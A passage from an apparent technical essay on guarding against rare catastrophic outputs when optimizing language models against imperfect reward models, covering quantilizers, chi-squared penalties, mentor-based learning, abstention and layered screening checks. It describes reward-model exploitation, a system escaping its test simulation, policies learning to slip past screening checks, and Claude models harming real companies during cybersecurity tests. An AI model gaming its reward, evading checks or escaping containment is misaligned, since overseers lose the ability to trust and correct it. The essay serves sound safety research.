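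The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, such as a language model or a reward model, because training creates patterns that its approximations ignore. ARC expects extending it to these networks to be much harder than the work so far. An estimate for the medication assistant would also require a formal description of the questions patients ask and a detector that reliably recognizes a dangerous dose.

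## Limiting optimization and guarding against catastrophic outputs

Developers who can't measure how often a system gives harmful answers can still limit how much optimization raises that rate. They can also handle catastrophes separately from average reward, for example by having the system ask a person for help or by checking each answer before a user sees it.

### Capping the probability ratio

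The simplest limit is to let no output become more than M times as likely as under the base policy. The same bound then applies to any group of outputs, so harmful answers occur at most M times as often as before. In the running example, a cap of 100 limits them to 1 in 1,000 answers, or 10,000 in ten million. This limit holds even if the developers don't know which answers are harmful or how the reward model ranks them.

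Best-of-N already has a cap of N, so a limit on N set by an audit also limits rare harm. A quantilizer gets a higher average score for the same cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, the distribution is the base policy, and the reward model's scores determine the ranking. Restricting the choice to the top fraction multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the quantilizer's cap is 1/q.

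The cost bound follows in one line. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be any cost that the scores leave out, and $\pi_q$ the quantilizer's policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

Sampling from the top 1% therefore causes at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the base policy. If each harmful answer does 10,000 units of harm, the base policy causes an average of 0.1 units per answer and the quantilizer up to 10. The quantilizer reaches that limit in the running example because all the harmful answers are at the top of the ranking.

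*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) generalizes this proof and Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal. If a developer wants the bound to hold for every possible cost, the policy can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely, because the whole cost might fall on that output. Among the policies that obey this cap, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it gives the top-ranked output as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next output, until no probability is left.

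A system could draw 1,000 outputs and return one of the ten highest-scored at random. It would return any given sample at most a tenth of the time, so the cap would be 1,000/10 = 100. Best-of-1,000 draws the same number of samples but has a cap of 1,000.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The proof requires a cost that is never negative. Carey writes the true reward as the score plus an unknown correction, which is negative wherever the score is too high. If the correction averages at least −k under the base policy and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least

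$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\hat r] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

In the running example, the correction is 0 for ordinary answers and −1 for harmful ones, so k is 0.00001 and c is 0. With q = 0.01, the true average is at most 0.001 below the average score. If the reward model could also underrate good answers by up to 0.1, the last term would be 9.9, and the guarantee would be useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Underrated good answers can cancel out overrated harmful ones in the base policy's average, so a small k would no longer mean that harm is rare. It is therefore better to apply the bound to harm alone than to the reward model's average error. Carey proves that if the correction has no limit in either direction, only imitating the base policy exactly has any guarantee.

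Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using demonstrations by human players. Systems trained only to maximize the score exploited it in all three. A simulated hopping robot got its score from leaning forward, and it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat these systems on every task. Compared with plain imitation of the players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points out that the trained quantilizers only approximate the one in the theorem.

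According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that caps multiply when harm depends on a combination of decisions, as with the two painkillers that are safe separately but dangerous together. If any single answer can become 100 times as likely, a particular pair can become 10,000 times as likely. The problem is worse if developers apply the cap to each token instead of each answer, because a cap of only 1.1 per token allows a 100-token answer to become about 13,800 times as likely.

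### Chi-squared penalties

Developers can also keep a penalty in the objective but choose one that rises faster than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. The chi-squared divergence is half of the coverage coefficient minus 1:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\left(C(\pi)-1\right).$$

When harmful answers rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the chi-squared divergence is about 5, compared with 0.06 for KL. But a hundredfold increase, to 1 in 1,000, adds only about 0.05 to the chi-squared divergence, so harmful answers may no longer be rare even when the total is low.

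The best policy under the penalty gives more information than the total. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives it as

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability ratio now grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, whereas under a KL penalty the ratio grows exponentially with the score. If scores run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, no ratio can be much above $R_{\max}/\beta$. In the running example with β = 0.05, harmful answers become 7 times as common under the chi-squared penalty and about 400 times as common under the KL penalty.

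The same β can produce different amounts of optimization in different methods, though, so a fair comparison should tune the methods until they all improve ordinary answers by the same amount. Suppose again that the true rewards of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, that the reward model scores these answers correctly, and that it still scores harmful answers 1.0. The base policy's ordinary answers average 0.70, and 100 in every ten million of its answers are harmful.

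| Method | Harmful answers in ten million when ordinary answers average 0.76 | When they average 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 250 (q = 0.4) | 1,000 (q = 0.1) |
| Best-of-N | 400 (N = 4) | 1,900 (N = 19) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 890 (β = 0.036) | 10,200 (β = 0.00225) |
| KL penalty | 58,000 (β = 0.042) | Nearly all (β = 0.01) |

The quantilizer does best here because the harmful answers score far above everything else and its cap doesn't depend on the size of that lead. Best-of-N also depends only on the ranking. Under both penalties, a larger lead produces a larger increase in probability, but this effect is much weaker with the chi-squared penalty.

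### InferenceTimePessimism

Chi-squared penalties don't require training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the best policy under the penalty when the system answers a prompt.

1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score them.
2. Find λ. Sort the scores and choose the λ for which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 across the N outputs.
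3. Calculate the largest weight any output could have, $M = (R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$.
4. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If N outputs in a row fail, draw one more and return it.

With β = 0.05 in the running example, λ is about 0.65. An ordinary answer has weight 1, a harmful answer has weight 7, and M is 7. The system accepts every harmful answer it draws but only one ordinary answer in seven, so it gives about 700 harmful answers in ten million. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of λ more accurate but doesn't raise this number. Best-of-N, by contrast, gives 952,000 harmful answers in ten million at N = 10,000.

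The paper's guarantee, leaving out constant factors, is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

for every sufficiently large N, where $\hat\pi$ is the resulting policy, C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. The second term is the price of being cautious, and the third covers the remaining exploitation of the reward model's errors. Setting β to $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant.

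This is still a guarantee about average reward. With C = 10 and the running example's mean squared error of 0.00001, the recommended β is 0.001 and each term of the regret bound is 0.01. At that β, harmful answers are about 300 times as common as under the base policy, or 30,000 in ten million, compared with 69,000 for best-of-N tuned in the same way. A developer who cares mainly about rare harm should choose a much larger β than the one that minimizes the bound.

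In the paper's GSM8K experiments, the extra caution clearly helped only with the smallest reward model. There, best-of-N had lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the next smallest, InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 5.6% and best-of-N by 4.1%, a difference within the margins of error. InferenceTimePessimism had no advantage with the two largest, where it raised accuracy by 12.0% and 12.4%, compared with 12.1% and 13.1% for best-of-N. These results use the best β for each reward model, which a developer without the correct answers would find harder to choose. The researchers suggest that best-of-N does well on such tasks because every answer is either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

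### When the base rate is already too high

All of these limits multiply the base rate, so none can bring harm below the base policy's level. In the running example, even a cap of 1, which means no optimization, leaves 100 harmful answers in ten million. With a cap of 100, meeting the one-in-a-billion target would require a base rate of one in 100 billion. Verifying that rate by random sampling would take about 300 billion labeled answers, none of them harmful.

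A cap also restricts good outputs. If an excellent answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base policy, a cap of 100 limits the system to giving it at most 1% of the time. The system can't make an exception for such an answer, because the scores alone don't distinguish it from a rare harmful one. Getting the harm rate below the base rate requires another source of information about what is harmful.

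### Learning about catastrophes before deployment

*Online Learning 2*, a post about another of Taylor's ideas, describes a learner that explores before it is deployed. Mistakes during exploration do no damage because the situations are simulated or human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions, so the learner can try policies that lead to catastrophe. Afterwards it must commit to a single policy that almost always avoids catastrophe.

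Each trial produces a reward and a measure of catastrophic risk. The learner's payoff is the reward minus a penalty, which is the risk divided by a tolerance τ. If τ is 0.0001, a certain catastrophe lowers the payoff by 10,000. A standard bandit algorithm would need a huge number of trials, since the number grows with the square of the payoff range, and most trials would contain no catastrophe.

Taylor's solution is to test the learner on inputs where catastrophes seem likely. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in deployment, and $\rho$ a policy's overall risk. The policy's true risk distribution is the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs. The testers guess it with a distribution $\hat q(x)$, which must give every input at least 1/a times its true probability in the risk distribution. The post calls this a "grain of truth". If $C(x)$ is the policy's risk on input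 $x$, the condition implies

$$\frac{p(x)}{\hat q(x)}\,C(x) \;\le\; a\rho.$$

The left side is the importance-sampling estimate from one trial. Its average is exactly ρ, and no observation can exceed a times ρ. The number of trials needed therefore depends on a, which measures the quality of the guess, and no longer on 1/τ. The post's bound grows with a², but in a comment Taylor called the square "almost certainly unnecessary".

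For example, suppose a version of the medication assistant always gives a dangerous dose for children who take a particular pair of drugs, and 1 in 100,000 questions is about such a child. The testers don't know about this pair, but they suspect that questions about children's doses are risky, and these make up 1 in 1,000 questions. If they test only questions about children's doses, a is 100, and about one test in 100 reveals the flaw. With 300 of these tests, they would have about a 95% chance of finding it, compared with about 0.3% for 300 random questions.

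The guess has to be good enough for every policy the learner might choose, and the post acknowledges that this may be very hard. If the testers leave out the dangerous questions entirely, *a* is infinite and there is no guarantee. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of deployment inputs and that at least one available policy carries no risk of catastrophe.

Exploration must also actually be harmless. The post notes that the method wouldn't work if the AI system could escape its simulation. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real companies showed that a test can have unintended real victims.

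The most difficult requirement for the medication assistant is an overseer who can recognize a catastrophe when assigning the risk in each trial. If the overseer finds a fluent but dangerous answer convincing and records its risk as zero, more trials on similar questions will make the learner more confident in a harmful policy. Using the reward model as the overseer would guarantee this failure, because it gives those answers the maximum score.

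### Asking a mentor for help

A system can also learn about danger without trying dangerous actions, by asking someone who already knows what to do. In the model by Plaut and colleagues, which multiplies the chances $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe in each round, regret is as follows, where $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ the agent's action and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

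Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. The guarantee therefore doesn't involve a reward model, so errors in one can't affect it.

The paper's assumption that safety carries over between similar inputs, called "local generalization", is that for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

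$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The constant L limits how quickly safety can fall with distance.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 100,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a demonstration in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent asks for help in only 1% of the sections, it has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over ten million rounds the agent has only about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding one, while the mentor is always safe.

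The positive result also requires a learnable class of mentor policies. Its algorithm runs a version of Hedge over these policies to limit the number of mistakes, and asks the mentor for help in a random fraction of rounds to keep learning. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it follows Hedge's suggestion only if the mentor took the same action on a past input close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it asks for help.

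For inputs with n dimensions, expected regret shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks at about $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both rates omit logarithms and factors for the difficulty of the policy class and the range of inputs. The figures below are for ten million rounds, with these factors set to 1.

| Dimensions | Regret term | Share of rounds with a request for help |
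|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 96% |

With ten dimensions, the regret term would take about $10^{42}$ rounds to reach 0.01. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but language models represent text with far more dimensions, so it doesn't give a usable rate for the medication assistant.

In the later paper on irreversible environments by Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound and the number of requests both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which they describe as barely sublinear when n is large. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the agent must measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. They suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with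 requests.

The basic rule could still be useful without its proof. A medication assistant could consult a pharmacist unless a pharmacist had already approved the same drug and dose for a very similar patient. The developers would have to group answers by drug and dose, because the exact wording is nearly always new. The rule compares the proposed action as well as the input, so it could catch a dangerous answer to an ordinary-looking question. But it would be only as safe as the pharmacist. The first paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

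### Abstaining when nobody is available

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that can't ask for help but can decline to act. For each input, it either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

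Caution is provably necessary when inputs can be so unusual that their average distance from the familiar input is infinite. In that case, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms always act in the first round because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution can't always succeed, however. Suppose 1,000 inputs all lie at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Following the policy even once could yield a reward of −999, but never following it could forfeit a reward of 1 on every input, or 1,000 in total. The system can't learn which situation it is in without following the policy.

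Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where past results haven't shown that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The medication assistant could abstain by referring the user to a pharmacist. The theory assumes that abstaining is perfectly safe, which is reasonable for a question about vitamins but not for one about an overdose at night. Distance from familiar inputs may also be a poor warning sign if the assistant sometimes gives dangerous answers to common questions.

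### Screening, repeated checks and averaging

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute also considers how to extend its low-stakes argument to high-stakes settings. Its suggestions include screening candidate actions before the system takes them, repeating the checks, and averaging over many outputs.

Screening can bring harm below the base rate, because a check adds information that the reward model lacks. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of harmful answers, and the system releases an answer only if it passes all three. Together, the checks miss 0.1% of harmful answers if their misses are independent, but 10% if they share one blind spot. In the running example, best-of-64 gave 6,400 harmful answers in ten million. Independent checks would let through about 6 of these, and checks with the same blind spot would let through 640.

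Even a small set of shared misses can account for most of the harmful answers that get through. Suppose each of the three checks misses 10% of harmful answers overall, but all three always miss the same 1% and miss the others independently. Together they miss about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent. A fourth check would reduce this only to about 1.0%, and adding more checks of the same kind could never bring it below 1%.

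Running the same model three times is therefore much less useful than combining different methods. For the medication assistant, one check could compare the dose with a drug database, so fluent wording wouldn't affect the result. The others could be a model trained on different data and a pharmacist who sees only the patient's details and the proposed dose. Developers can test whether the misses overlap by planting 1,000 harmful answers. Suppose each check misses 100 of them. About one would get past all three checks if the misses were independent, but 100 would if every check missed the same answers.

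The strictest target is harder to reach because cutting 6,400 expected harmful answers to 0.01 requires a combined miss rate of about 1 in 640,000. Six independent checks that each missed 10% of harmful answers would achieve this. But proving that miss rate directly would take about 1.9 million planted harmful answers with no misses, and the planted answers would have to resemble the ones the system produces.

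Checks also block good answers. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary answers, about 3% of those answers, or 300,000 in ten million, fail at least one check. The system then needs a fallback, such as human review or a safe default answer. Developers should avoid using the checks as a training reward, because the policy could learn to produce the harmful answers that the checks miss.

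Combining several answers helps when a system occasionally makes a mistake on a question it usually gets right. The assistant could draw nine recommended doses from the base policy and return the median. Returning the mean would be dangerous. If eight answers recommended 10 mg and one recommended 1,000 mg, the mean would be 120 mg, but the median would still be 10 mg. When all dangerous doses are too high, the median is dangerous only if at least five of the nine doses are dangerous. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, this happens about 0.09% of the time.

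Taking the median doesn't help on questions that the assistant usually gets wrong. If 60% of the answers to a question are dangerous, the median is dangerous 73% of the time, so using it makes the result worse. An overall error rate of 1 in 100,000 could come from occasional mistakes spread across all questions or from a few questions on which the assistant is always wrong. Asking the same questions repeatedly can show which is the case, and is worth doing before relying on a median.

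### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Where it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-ratio cap or quantilizer | Optimization makes a rare harmful output much more common | The base rate is already too high, or harm comes from a combination of outputs |
| Chi-squared penalty, including InferenceTimePessimism | Optimization exploits large errors on outputs the base policy rarely gives | Tuning for average reward still allows a large increase in rare harm |
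| Exploration on suspected catastrophes | Ordinary training data contain too few catastrophes to learn from | Testers leave out the dangerous inputs, or the overseer doesn't recognize the harm |
| Asking a mentor | The system would have to risk irreparable harm to learn what is safe | The mentor is wrong, or the system misjudges which cases are similar |
| Abstaining | An unfamiliar input arrives and no mentor is available | Doing nothing is also harmful, or the danger lies in familiar inputs |
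| Screening before release | The system produces a harmful answer despite other safeguards | The answer is convincing enough to pass the check |
| Repeated checks | A single check sometimes misses harm at random | All the checks share a blind spot |
| Median of several answers | The system occasionally errs on a question it usually gets right | The system gets the question wrong most of the time |
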